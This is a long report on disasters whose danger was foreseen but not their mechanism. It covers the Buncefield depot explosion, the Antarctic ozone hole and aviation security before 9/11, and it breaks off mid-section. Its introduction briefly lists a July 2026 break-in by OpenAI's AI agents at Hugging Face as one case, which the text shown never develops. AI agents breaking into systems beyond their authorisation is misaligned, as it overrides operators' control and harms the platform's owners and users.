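# Catastrophes foreseen in general but not in mechanism

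## What it means to foresee a danger but not its mechanism

A forecaster can be right that some harm is coming but wrong about how it will happen. Suppose a family buys a house on low ground near a river. They expect the cellar to flood one day, so they stack sandbags by the back door and check the river level every winter. Then, while the river is still within its banks, a summer cloudburst overwhelms the street sewer and water comes up through the drain in the cellar floor. The family had never considered that route, and the sandbags do nothing to stop it.

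Whole professions have been in the family's position. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would slowly thin the ozone layer. The loss appeared as a hole over Antarctica, caused by chemical reactions that their models left out.

The *danger* is the broad harm a forecaster warns of, such as a flooded cellar, ozone loss or a pandemic. The *mechanism* is the chain of causes that produces the harm. *Partial foresight* means getting the danger right but the mechanism wrong, or not giving a mechanism at all.

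### The parts of a forecast

A forecaster who has named a danger can still be right or wrong about four other things: the cause that starts the harm, the mechanism that leads from the cause to the damage, the place and time of the damage, and its size. The family were roughly right about the cause (heavy rain), wrong about the mechanism and right about the place. They had said only that it would happen "one day", which no flood could have contradicted, so they get no credit for the timing.

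This report applies the same four parts to six disasters: the ozone hole, the hijackings of September 11, 2001, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the financial crisis of 2008, Covid-19 in Britain, and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

It is hard to say what counts as foreseeing a mechanism, because any causal path can be broken into smaller steps and nobody predicts all of them correctly. If the family had expected river water at the back door and it had come in at the side door, they would have been wrong only about a minor detail. A workable test is whether knowing the true path would have changed the precautions. Here it would have, because sandbags against the river don't stop water coming up through a drain, which takes a non-return valve.

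Sandbags and valves are *mechanism-specific measures*, which work only if the harm comes by the expected mechanism. Keeping the piano upstairs is a *general measure* because it helps wherever the water comes from. *On the Plumage of Birds* (Taleb, 2010) gives the Maginot Line as a military example of a mechanism-specific measure. In Taleb's view, the French had learned from history "with too much precision". After the First World War they fortified the route of the previous German invasion, and in the next war Hitler's army went around the fortifications.

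A *threat model* is an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps and under which conditions. The family's threat model was roughly that heavy rain upstream would lift the river over its bank, and the water would run down the sloping garden to the house and come in under the back door. This is more useful than just expecting a flood, because it shows where to put the sandbags. It is also easier to get wrong, because every added step is another claim that has to hold.

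### Complete surprises, lucky guesses and ignored warnings

Taleb calls the extreme case of surprise a *black swan*, after the birds that Europeans thought impossible until they reached Australia. He defines it as an event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, that has an extreme impact, and that people afterwards explain in ways that make it look predictable. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, in *Unknowns, Black Swans and the risk/uncertainty distinction*, trace such surprises to possibilities that nobody has imagined, and to which nobody can therefore assign a probability. Partial foresight is a milder condition, in which somebody did imagine the danger and there was often a budget and an office to plan for it.

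The difference between foreseeing a danger and foreseeing its mechanism looks more or less sharp depending on how finely one describes the event. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017) illustrates this with the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a blowout on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Every risk analysis for an oil well includes a blowout, but probably none included the combination of failures that caused this one: the crew misread pressure tests and missed data showing that fluid was entering the well, the system for diverting gas failed, and so did the valve that should have cut the pipe and sealed the well. The event surprises nobody when described only as a blowout, but its full causal history surprises everybody, as that of nearly any accident would.

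A lucky guess is harder to tell apart from partial foresight, because both get the danger right and the mechanism wrong. They differ in whether the forecaster's reasons had anything to do with what happened. The family's reasons did, because their house stands on low ground, where water collects whether it comes from a river or a sewer, so their reasons for fearing a river flood largely applied to a sewer flood too. If a washing-machine hose had split upstairs instead, the cellar would still have flooded and the family could still have said they expected it, but the low ground and the river would have played no part. Someone who predicts a stock market crash every January has made much the same kind of lucky guess when one finally comes.

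Ignoring a warning is a different kind of failure, a failure to act. Amyotte, Margeson and colleagues describe a clear case in *There is no such thing as a black swan process incident*. On August 6, 2012, a pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and a cloud of hydrocarbon vapour engulfed nineteen employees, all of whom escaped. About 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment in the following weeks. Sulfidation corrosion, a common form of damage in refineries, had thinned the pipe. Corrosion inspections at the refinery had already found warning signs, and the same kind of corrosion had caused incidents at other Chevron refineries and a fire at a BP refinery. People inside the company already knew of both the danger and its mechanism, so a better forecast would have added little.

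Real cases are often mixtures, so it matters whose foresight is in question. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Krausmann and Necci, 2021) describes a fire at a Texas chemical plant during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The plant stored organic peroxides, which burn by themselves unless kept cold. Its insurer had warned the company that the site was at risk of flooding, but the company ignored the warning and did not treat the flooding of its power and cooling systems as credible. When the water came, the plant lost both, and the peroxides caught fire. The company had, at best, a partial picture of the danger.

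### Surprise for whom

The risk researcher Terje Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, builds this into the definition. For Aven a black swan is an extreme event that is surprising relative to somebody's knowledge and beliefs, and it can surprise in three ways:

- **Nobody knew.** The event was outside everyone's knowledge, experts included.
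- **Some people knew, and the risk analysts did not.** Aven calls these "unknown knowns".
- **The analysts knew of the possibility and judged its probability negligible.**

A Norwegian Oil and Gas Association report, to which Aven was a key contributor, illustrates the difference with a man named John who drinks every day from a container that normally holds water. One day it holds poison. If John never thought of that possibility, but other people know such things happen, the poison is an unknown known. If analysts had listed the poisons that might get into the container but ruled this one out on physical grounds, they wrongly judged it negligible. The report's examples of ignorance shared by a whole field include open-air gas explosions. Until about 1960, engineers accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air, a belief supported by experiments that had used too little gas.

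Taleb also argues that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer, so the September 11 attacks were one for the victims but certainly not for the perpetrators.

Some safety researchers dislike this relativity, with some reason. Krausmann and Necci reserve the term "black swan" for what nobody knew. They argue that applying it to the other two kinds hides the fact that better risk management could have prevented an accident, or that somebody had chosen to accept the risk, and that it gives companies a loophole in court. Amyotte and colleagues deny that black swans occur in the process industries at all. They also show how loosely specialists use the label, noting that Murphy and Conner counted Deepwater Horizon as a black swan in 2012 but not in 2013.

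The strict usage seems right for assigning blame, because surprise is a poor excuse when the knowledge was readily available. But judging a forecast means asking what the forecaster could have known, and Aven's distinctions are better suited to that. The phrase "black swan" is clearest when it means only a complete surprise.

### Buncefield, 2005

In chemical safety, *Atypical Accident Scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues, 2013) defines an *atypical accident scenario* as one that deviates from normal expectations of unwanted events or from the worst case that analysts use as their reference. The usual methods of hazard identification therefore miss it, or analysts leave it out without a proper assessment. In the paper's two main examples, the accident was worse than the assumed worst case, which was a fire. Safety reports for a fertiliser factory in Toulouse assumed a fire in stored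 ammonium nitrate, but in 2001 the ammonium nitrate exploded and killed 30 people. At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, the assumed worst case was a pool fire, in which the surface of spilled petrol burns.

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board described the depot's planning history in its initial report of July 2006. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, set a distance around the depot within which local planners had to consult it about certain new buildings. In 1983 it used a standard 250 metres from the site boundary, assuming that the main hazard was heat from a fire inside the bund, the wall around the tanks. By 1996 it assumed a worse case, in which petrol from a bursting tank would surge over the bund wall and burn outside it. Yet a calculation specific to the site reduced the distance to 190 metres, and another in 2001 reduced it to 185.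 The regulator kept improving its estimate of a pool fire, but the land-use calculations did not include a huge vapour cloud from the storage tanks, which planners thought was not credible enough.

On the evening of December 10, 2005, a pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol to a tank at the depot. At about three the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck. Petrol kept arriving at about 550 cubic metres an hour, and the system that should have shut off the supply apparently did not operate. At about 5:20 the tank overflowed. The petrol broke into droplets as it fell, and the droplets evaporated quickly into a vapour heavier than air. By 5:38 a camera showed mist flowing out of the bund. Eight minutes later the mist was about two metres deep, and at 6:01 the cloud exploded.

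The explosions and the fire that followed injured 43 people, none seriously, and destroyed the premises of 20 businesses, according to the Board's final report, *The Buncefield Incident* (2008). Nobody died. The explosions happened early on a Sunday. Some 16,500 people worked on the neighbouring industrial estate, so a weekday explosion would very likely have been far worse. *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Cozzani and colleagues, 2012) puts the damage at £1 billion.

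The official forecast correctly identified the place and predicted that petrol would escape from a large tank there, catch fire and threaten the neighbours. It was half right about the cause, since the planners expected a tank to burst and this one overflowed. It got the mechanism wrong and greatly underestimated the size of the event. Even a standard method for calculating vapour cloud explosions would have predicted a blast pressure of only 20 to 50 millibars in the open car parks nearby. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board estimated the actual pressure at 700 to 1,000 millibars, at least fourteen times as much.

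Different parts of the Buncefield accident fit each of Aven's three kinds of surprise. Some people knew that spilled petrol could form an explosive cloud. The Board listed seven earlier incidents with similarities, from Houston in 1962 to Laem Chabang in Thailand in 1999, and four of them began with an overfilled petrol tank. British experts at first thought Buncefield was unprecedented, as the Board's chairman, Lord Newton, conceded in a note to the Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* of August 2007. Amyotte and colleagues therefore class the accident as an unknown known "at best". That label is slightly too simple, because the operators and the regulator had considered a vapour cloud at the bay where road tankers loaded. They had judged it less of a hazard to the neighbours than a large pool fire, which is close to Aven's category of events judged to have negligible probability.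 Nobody knew why the blast was so violent in open ground. Nearly two years after the accident, Newton's expert group still could not find a single scenario that explained all the evidence.

The precautions were designed for a pool fire and worked poorly against a vapour cloud. The bunds could hold liquid, but the vapour flowed over them. The pumphouse that supplied the whole site with firefighting water stood next to the bund and downhill from it, and an explosion, probably of vapour that had drifted inside, put it out of action. A plate at the top of the tank was meant to direct sprinkler water down its sides and cool it in a fire. In tests, the plate helped to break the overflowing petrol into droplets, so it may have contributed to the vapour cloud explosion. The general measure of keeping the petrol in the tank would have prevented both a pool fire and a vapour cloud, and the Board put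 that first among its concerns.

Every case of this kind raises the questions of how much credit a forecaster deserves for getting the danger right but the mechanism wrong, and what such foresight is good for. Foresight that deserves more credit can turn out to be less useful. Buncefield's planners deserve some credit for treating the depot as dangerous to its neighbours, but much of the protection built on their forecast failed. The family by the river might deserve less, because they thought only about the river, but they would have saved the piano if their forecast had led them to keep it upstairs.

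## The Antarctic ozone hole, 1974 to 1987

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, would damage the ozone layer. They were right about the danger and its cause, but the worst damage came at an altitude, in a place and by a mechanism that nobody had described. Governments agreed to restrict the gases before scientists had settled how the damage happened.

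Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise reach the ground and cause more skin cancer and cataracts. CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers liked them because they were inert, and used them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and plastic foam.

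### The warning of 1974

The work began as a puzzle about where the gases went. In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock found one of them in every air sample from a voyage between England and Antarctica, in amounts that roughly matched everything industry had ever made. Apparently nothing was removing it. Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, recalls that he and Molina set out to discover its eventual fate, although neither had much experience of atmospheric chemistry. Their argument went like this:

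1. CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere. The sunlight there cannot break them up, rain does not wash them out because they barely dissolve in water, and they do not react with the chemicals that destroy most other pollutants.
2. Over decades they drift up to about 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone. Harsher ultraviolet light reaches them there, splits them and releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom destroys ozone and comes out of the process unchanged, so it can do the same again.

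The third step takes two reactions:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine. By Rowland's figures, a chlorine atom repeats this cycle about a thousand times before it reacts with methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, which later releases the chlorine again.

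The second reaction needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful only at great height. Largely for that reason, the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen calculated in 1974 that ozone loss would be greatest near 40 kilometres (Susan Solomon, *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, 1999). Most ozone lies between about 10 and 30 kilometres, so even a severe loss near 40 kilometres would reduce the total only slightly.

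Molina and Rowland calculated that if CFC emissions continued at their 1972 level until the middle of the twenty-first century, the eventual loss of ozone would be 10% or more. Because the gases last for decades, they expected the damage to keep growing for some time after emissions fell. They called for a worldwide ban. They also noted that their calculation covered only reactions between gases, and that chemists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine might react with particles in the stratosphere.

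### How the estimates moved

By the early 1980s official estimates of ozone loss were lower. In 1982 an evaluation by the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that the world would lose 5 to 9% of its ozone in 100 years if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014, *The Antarctic ozone hole*).

Some later figures were lower still. An international assessment with about 150 contributing scientists went to the printers at the end of 1985. Its opening chapter, *Introduction and Science Summary*, reports that if CFC emissions stayed at their 1980 level, models that treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column predicted an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 8%. Models that also included latitude predicted a loss of 9% on average, 4% in the tropics and 14% near the poles. Other gases offset some of this. When the modellers also let carbon dioxide, methane and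 nitrous oxide increase, and let CFC emissions grow by no more than 1.5% a year, the predicted loss over the next 70 years was less than 3%. In one scenario the predictions ranged from a loss of 3.5% to a very slight gain.

These numbers rest on different assumptions about emissions, so they aren't strictly comparable. But anyone who had followed them up to 1985 would have concluded that the problem was slow and smaller than it had looked in 1974. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) describes a consensus at NASA and elsewhere that ozone would decline by about 1% per decade, too little to detect for at least ten years.

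### What the British found at Halley

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s. The instrument compared two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one that ozone absorbs and one that it hardly affects. The comparison gave the total ozone overhead in Dobson units. One hundred units would form a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.

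In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published the record. The October average was 300 to 320 units through the 1960s, began to fall in the late 1970s, and dropped below 200 in 1984. The timing within the year was also odd. Later measurements at Halley showed that ozone was close to its historical level at the end of August, when the Antarctic winter ends, and then fell steeply through September.

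The instrument at Halley could not show the height of the loss. Balloons did that, first from the Japanese station at Syowa and then from American bases, and they put nearly all of it between about 12 and 25 kilometres, in the thick of the ozone layer. The loss therefore differed from the forecasts in almost every respect except its cause:

| | Forecast | Antarctica |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height | Greatest near 40 km | About 12 to 25 km |
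| Place | Worldwide, more towards the poles | Concentrated over one continent |
| Season | All year, with some variation | Spring, mostly September |
| Onset | A few per cent, visible some time in the 21st century | Visible by the late 1970s |
| Size | 5 to 9% of global ozone after a century | About 30% of October ozone within a decade or so |

Farman and his colleagues suspected CFCs because ozone had fallen as CFC levels rose. They also thought the extreme cold of the Antarctic spring contributed. They were right about both, but they had not identified the chemical reactions that destroyed the ozone.

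### Did NASA's software throw the hole away?

In *What did NASA know?*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) admits that he often told the popular version of the ozone hole's discovery before he looked into it. In that version, a NASA satellite had been recording the hole for years, but the software rejected the readings as impossible, and nobody knew about the hole until British scientists published their findings.

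The software calculated ozone from reflected ultraviolet light using 21 standard profiles, which were based on earlier measurements and had totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. The method was unreliable far outside that range, so the program flagged any result below 180 but did not delete it. When the satellite team processed the data for October 1983, many flags appeared over Antarctica. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data, write that colleagues spotted the problem within hours. They date this to June 1984, but Schmidt writes that the processing started in August.

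The team first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year. They soon ruled that out and looked for a measurement from the ground. The South Pole station had reported about 300 units for the same month, which was normal, but the figure was wrong because the operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument. The team could have resolved the conflict with Halley's figures, but the British had not sent them to the international archive. The team trusted the satellite data only after the South Pole's readings for October 1984 arrived and matched it. In December 1984 they submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August, and Farman's paper appeared before the conference took place.

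An earlier chance was missed in October 1983, when Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre that Halley was recording about 200 units and asked whether satellite data could confirm it. The head of the balloon branch there forwarded the letter to a colleague who worked on ozone measurements. The satellite team was at a different NASA centre, and there is no record that anyone contacted it.

Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, but the abstract supports them because it predates the British paper by five months. In an oral history interview, which a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article, Farman complained that NASA would spend millions on a satellite and not pay one person to look at the data. He did grant that "at least they didn't delete it".

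Expectations delayed the discovery, mostly by affecting how people interpreted the data. A drop of that size looked to them like an instrument fault, and measurements from the ground station they trusted as a check happened to support that explanation.

### How the hole forms

At any given moment, most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is harmless to ozone. Soon after leaving a CFC, it ends up in hydrogen chloride (HCl) or chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which chemists call *reservoir gases* because they hold chlorine in a form that doesn't attack ozone. Modelers assumed that these gases would hold nearly all the chlorine in the lower stratosphere. This is true in most of the world, but over Antarctica the gases release their chlorine during the winter.

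When the sun sets in March, the air above Antarctica cools and a belt of strong westerly wind, the *polar vortex*, forms around it and keeps out milder air from lower latitudes. At 20 kilometres the temperature stays below −80 °C from mid-May to mid-October. The stratosphere is so dry that clouds rarely form in it, but at these temperatures they do. Some consist of water ice. Others form at slightly higher temperatures from nitric acid and water, as Hamill and Toon (1991) explain in *Polar Stratospheric Clouds and the Ozone Hole*.

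On the surface of the cloud particles, the two reservoir gases react with each other:

- HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine (Cl₂) escapes into the air, where even the weak light of early spring can split it into atoms. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, and the largest of these sink out of the stratosphere, taking their nitrogen with them. Losing the nitrogen makes the ozone loss worse, because without nitrogen dioxide, chlorine monoxide can't quickly turn back into its reservoir, chlorine nitrate.

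Even so, the cycle that Molina and Rowland described in 1974 could not have made the hole. It needs free oxygen atoms, and there are very few of those in the lower stratosphere when the sun is barely above the horizon. In 1987 Mario Molina and Luisa Molina identified a cycle that does without them. When there is a great deal of chlorine monoxide about, two molecules of it can join to form a pair, or *dimer*:

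- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ (this happens twice)
- ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
- Cl₂O₂ + light → Cl + ClOO
- ClOO → Cl + O₂

Both chlorine atoms are free again at the end of the cycle, and two molecules of ozone have become three of ordinary oxygen. According to Solomon, this cycle causes about 75% of the ozone loss in the hole. A related cycle involving both chlorine and bromine causes about 20%. Much of the bromine also comes from manufactured chemicals, including the halons in fire extinguishers.

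From late August the two cycles remove 1 to 2% of the ozone a day. By early October almost none remains between 16 and 20 kilometres. Later in the spring the air warms, the vortex breaks up and ozone flows in from the north. The Arctic has about as much chlorine, but mountains and contrasts between land and sea disturb its vortex and keep it warmer, so fewer clouds form and less ozone is lost.

### Settling the cause

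Nobody could have given that account in 1985. Measurements from Antarctica were scarce, and there were credible explanations that did not involve CFCs. According to one, the returning sun warmed the lower stratosphere and made it rise, drawing up ozone-poor air from below. According to another, high solar activity around 1980 had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone.

Each explanation could be checked against measurements. If air was rising, gases from the lower atmosphere such as nitrous oxide should have been unusually abundant in the hole, but measurements of these gases showed that the air was sinking. If nitrogen oxides had destroyed the ozone, they should have been plentiful and the loss should have been worst higher up, but they were scarce and the loss was low down. Some researchers attributed the loss to a colder stratosphere. Rowland points out that temperatures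 in August and September had stayed within their old range, and that the air was slow to warm only from October, because the hole had left less ozone to absorb sunlight.

Several groups contributed to the chlorine explanation. In 1986 Solomon and three colleagues, Rowland among them, proposed that the reservoir gases reacted on the clouds. Two other groups suggested that bromine was involved, and two more that some of the clouds contained nitric acid. Solomon's group had found the right surface reaction, but she later wrote that the cycle they favoured at first was too slow to destroy enough ozone by early spring. The dimer cycle later explained how enough ozone could be destroyed in time.

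Direct evidence came from two expeditions. In 1986 a team at the American base at McMurdo used a microwave receiver and found about 100 times as much chlorine monoxide near 20 kilometres as gas reactions alone could produce. In August and September 1987 scientists flew instruments from Punta Arenas in Chile into the vortex on the ER-2, a research aircraft that cruises at about 18 kilometres. On August 23, when the sun had been back for only a few days, they found large amounts of chlorine monoxide inside the vortex, but about as much ozone inside as outside. On September 16 the chlorine monoxide was still there and about two-thirds of the ozone at that height was gone. The edge of the vortex was ragged that day, and as the aircraft crossed it, ozone fell almost exactly where chlorine monoxide rose, and vice versa.

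The order of events is the most persuasive evidence for the chlorine explanation. The chlorine was active before the ozone disappeared, and the ozone disappeared once there was sunlight, as the explanation requires. Laboratory work in the same year showed that the reservoir gases react with each other quickly on ice.

### Why the models left it out

Chemists had some reason to ignore clouds in the stratosphere, where the relative humidity is below 1% at a typical temperature. Travellers had reported clouds there for more than a century, and the explorer Robert Falcon Scott admired one in his diary in August 1911, but scientists regarded them as pretty and rare. Researchers using satellite data first reported in 1982 that the clouds were widespread over Antarctica every winter. Modellers also had little information about surface reactions to put into their equations. According to *Introduction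 and Science Summary*, scientists recognised that these reactions were important in the lower atmosphere, which is full of droplets and dust, but even there their understanding was "rudimentary".

Some earlier findings were clues to the hole. In 1978 the physicist John Noxon reported that nitrogen dioxide dropped abruptly towards the poles. Nobody could explain this "Noxon cliff" at the time, but its cause turned out to be closely tied to the chemistry of the hole. Solomon thinks scientists might arguably have predicted the hole if they had understood the cliff better. In 1984 Rowland's colleague Sato found that hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate reacted very fast in laboratory vessels, even those coated to discourage reactions on the walls. Different researchers had Noxon's measurements, the satellite pictures of clouds and Sato's reaction. Farman said in the same interview that he was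 as guilty as anyone of not thinking of Antarctica, though "when you look back with hindsight it is perfectly obvious".

Meanwhile, knowledge of the gas chemistry kept improving, and the improvement misled people. Laboratories revised the rates of several important reactions, including the one between chlorine monoxide and free oxygen. The revisions generally brought the models into better agreement with measured profiles of trace gases, although the models still had known faults, such as too little ozone above 35 kilometres. Over the same years, their forecasts moved towards a small loss of ozone in the distant future, while a large loss was already under way over Halley. Climate researchers use the term *negative learning* for cases like this, in which new information moves scientific opinion away from what turns out to be the right answer. Christie (2009) writes in *The scientific consensus*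 that as the predicted losses shrank, the wider scientific community came to see the problem as less serious.

In one exercise, modellers tried to measure their uncertainty by running a model many times while varying the reaction rates and similar quantities across their plausible ranges. With CFC emissions at the 1980 rate, the predicted ozone loss was 5.7%, give or take 5.4 percentage points, with a long tail towards larger losses. This range covered only uncertainty about reactions already in the model, and no choice of rates could make up for a missing reaction. O'Reilly, Brysse and colleagues (2011) found in *Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments* that the ozone assessments generally described uncertainty about the numbers in a model fairly well, but were much worse at describing uncertainty about its structure, which they sometimes left out altogether. Crutzen, who had predicted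 the loss near 40 kilometres, later co-wrote *Learning about ozone depletion* (2008), which uses the history of ozone chemistry to show how scientific learning can mislead policy makers, particularly when observations are few and models are simple.

The official estimates were for the whole world, and as global totals they were not absurd, since Hamill and Toon estimate that the hole destroys only about 3% of the ozone in the stratosphere. But the forecasts placed the loss decades too late and spread it too thinly. The gas models were also right about the upper stratosphere. By the late 1990s ozone near 40 kilometres had fallen by about 10%, with the greatest loss at the height Crutzen had calculated. The mechanism proposed in 1974 was real, but a different one did the most damage.

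The term "black swan", which Bhartia and McPeters apply to the discovery, fits only in part. Nobody had warned of a hole over Antarctica in spring, and it astonished the specialists. But more than ten years earlier, Molina and Rowland had warned that CFCs would destroy ozone, given sound reasons, and recommended an end to their production. The case is an unusually good example of partial foresight because the forecasters named the cause as well as the danger.

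### A treaty before an explanation

Several governments had restricted CFCs on their own before they heard about the hole, and the United Nations Environment Programme had begun work on a treaty in 1981. Twenty-one nations adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper. It was a framework for cooperation, with limits on CFCs to come in a later protocol. Negotiators agreed on that protocol in Montreal on September 16, 1987, the same day the ER-2 flew through the depleted vortex.

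Accounts differ on how much the hole influenced the negotiators. Douglass and colleagues call it a vivid backdrop to the talks, but note that scientists were still debating its cause. Bhartia and McPeters think it arguably had no direct influence on the signing, though it greatly helped the public and policy makers to accept the phase-out. Either way, the negotiators acted before scientists had agreed on the mechanism.

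They didn't need one, because all the routes start with chlorine from CFCs. That chlorine destroys ozone near 40 kilometres with the help of free oxygen atoms, and over Antarctica with the help of clouds, so making less of the gas reduces both losses. In the terms of the flooded cellar, cutting CFCs was a general measure. If the hole had turned out to be caused by rising air or the sun, the cuts would not have closed it, but they would still have protected the upper stratosphere, which was their original purpose.

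Measures that act later in the chain look much worse. Solomon reports that schemes to interfere with the chlorine chemistry have proved impractical. Sunlight maintains the ozone layer with about three times the power humanity generated in 1970, so supplying even a small part of that power to make new ozone would be extremely expensive.

Knowing the true mechanism in advance would still have helped. Scientists would have watched Antarctica in September instead of looking for a change of 1% per decade, and governments would probably have moved sooner. The first version of the Montreal Protocol only limited production, and revisions in 1992 brought the ban. By then the chemistry was clear, which presumably made a ban easier to defend. But the case for the Protocol did not depend on knowing every step of the chemistry. As late as 2007, new results cast doubt on one step, and RealClimate (2007),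 a blog by climate scientists, argued that this did not undermine the Protocol because many observations linked chlorine and bromine to the ozone loss.

The controls worked. The concentrations of the main CFCs in the lower atmosphere stopped rising around 2000. Douglass and colleagues compare this with a simulation in which emissions keep growing by 3% a year. In that simulation, October ozone over Antarctica is below 50 Dobson units by 2060, about a sixth of its level in the 1960s, and ozone losses are large over the entire globe.

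Recovery is slow because the gases last so long. The hole has stopped growing and shows signs of healing, but it will keep coming back each spring for decades. Scientists have also had to correct their forecasts of the recovery. Between the international assessments of 2006 and 2022, they pushed back the expected date for chlorine and bromine to return to their 1980 level by more than 12 years on a like-for-like basis. About four of those years come from changes in how they estimate the CFCs still held in old equipment and foam, and about three from underestimated emissions of carbon tetrachloride, another chlorine compound.

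Particles also affect ozone outside the polar regions. Some of the same surface reactions occur on droplets of sulphuric acid, which are more abundant after volcanic eruptions. Ozone at middle latitudes fell to record lows after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, and smoke from the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020 had a similar effect.

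## The hijackings of September 11, 2001

On the morning of September 11, 2001, nineteen men from al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist group, hijacked four airliners in the eastern United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died.

American officials spent the summer of 2001 expecting an attack by al Qaeda. Government files already described the use of hijacked aircraft as weapons, but officials had set the idea aside as unlikely. The ozone chemists of 1974, by contrast, could not have described the Antarctic hole, because nobody yet knew the chemistry.

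### The warnings

The broadest warning came from the Hart-Rudman Commission, a panel named after the two former senators who chaired it. In September 1999 it looked 25 years ahead and concluded that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers". *New World Coming*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the panel expected the attackers to use weapons of mass destruction. In a later report, the panel called a direct attack on American soil likely within 25 years. It was right about the danger and its scale but expected the wrong weapons, and a 25-year window made the forecast easier to get right.

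In a July 1995 estimate, US intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and listed vulnerable targets, including the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the US government, considers the estimate an excellent summary of what was then known (*Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its final report). The agencies updated the estimate in 1997, mentioning bin Laden in three sentences, and did not produce another before the attacks.

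By the summer of 2001, warnings were coming almost daily. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, named after a remark by George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, describes several of them. On June 22 the CIA warned all its station chiefs of a possible al Qaeda suicide attack on an American target within days. On June 28 Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote that the signs of attack planning "had reached a crescendo". On July 5 the CIA told the attorney general that preparations for several attacks were nearly or fully complete, and that he should expect little further warning.

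That last briefing, like most of the reporting, covered only threats abroad, so the government acted there. It moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain, closed its embassy in Yemen, and worked with some 20 countries on operations against cells linked to al Qaeda. At home, it advised agencies to be vigilant.

President Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered on August 6 with a daily brief headed *Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US*. It was the 36th item on bin Laden or al Qaeda that the president had received that year, and the first about an attack at home. The analysts cited an uncorroborated 1998 report that bin Laden wanted to hijack an aircraft and trade it for prisoners, and suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks". They did not suggest that anyone might use the aircraft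 itself as a weapon.

The officials were right about the culprit and roughly right about the timing. Most expected an attack abroad, though they never ruled out one in the United States. They also underestimated the attack's size. On September 4 Clarke, who was as alarmed as anyone, asked the national security adviser to imagine the day after an attack that had killed "hundreds" of Americans.

### What aviation security was built to stop

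The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which set the security rules for American airlines, worried most about bombs. Jane Garvey, who ran it, said after the attacks that all its security directives had been "geared toward explosives".

This ranking had a basis in past attacks. Three bombings in the 1980s, of Air India, Korean Air and Pan Am flights, had killed 714 people. Hijackings were far more common, with 64 worldwide between 1996 and 2000 compared with three cases of sabotage. But hijackers usually wanted transport or political concessions, so they had an interest in keeping their passengers alive. Nobody had hijacked or bombed an American airliner for over ten years. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Report* (2004), several officials took this as proof that checkpoints had solved the hijacking problem. One airline's security director described the attitude as "if it ain't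 broke, don't fix it".

The screening of passengers followed from the same ranking. In 1998 a computer program replaced an older manual system for picking out passengers who might be a risk. Under the old system these passengers had been searched more closely. Under the new rules the airline only had to scan their checked bags for explosives, or keep the bags off the plane until the passenger had boarded. Holding the bags makes sense against a bomber who wants to survive. The program picked out eight of the nineteen hijackers, and a check-in agent at Washington's Dulles airport picked out two more who seemed suspicious. The extra checks applied only to their checked luggage, and several of them had none.

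At the checkpoint, metal detectors were set to find anything with at least as much metal as a small handgun. The guidelines banned knives with blades of four inches or more and allowed shorter ones. They restricted "box cutters" but permitted "pocket utility knives", and did not explain how to tell them apart. At Dulles two of the hijackers set off two detectors each, and the screener waved them through after a hand search that an expert later called "marginal at best". A better screener might not have helped much. The 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* gives as its best hypothesis that a number of the hijackers carried permitted knives, which a screener would have had to hand back. (Some also got Mace or pepper spray aboard, which the rules did prohibit.)

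The remaining defences were weak. The FAA's list of people airlines had to refuse or search had fewer than 20 names, while the State Department's watchlist had tens of thousands, including, by then, two of the hijackers. Air marshals flew almost entirely on international routes, and cockpit doors could be forced open.

### Comply, stay calm, land

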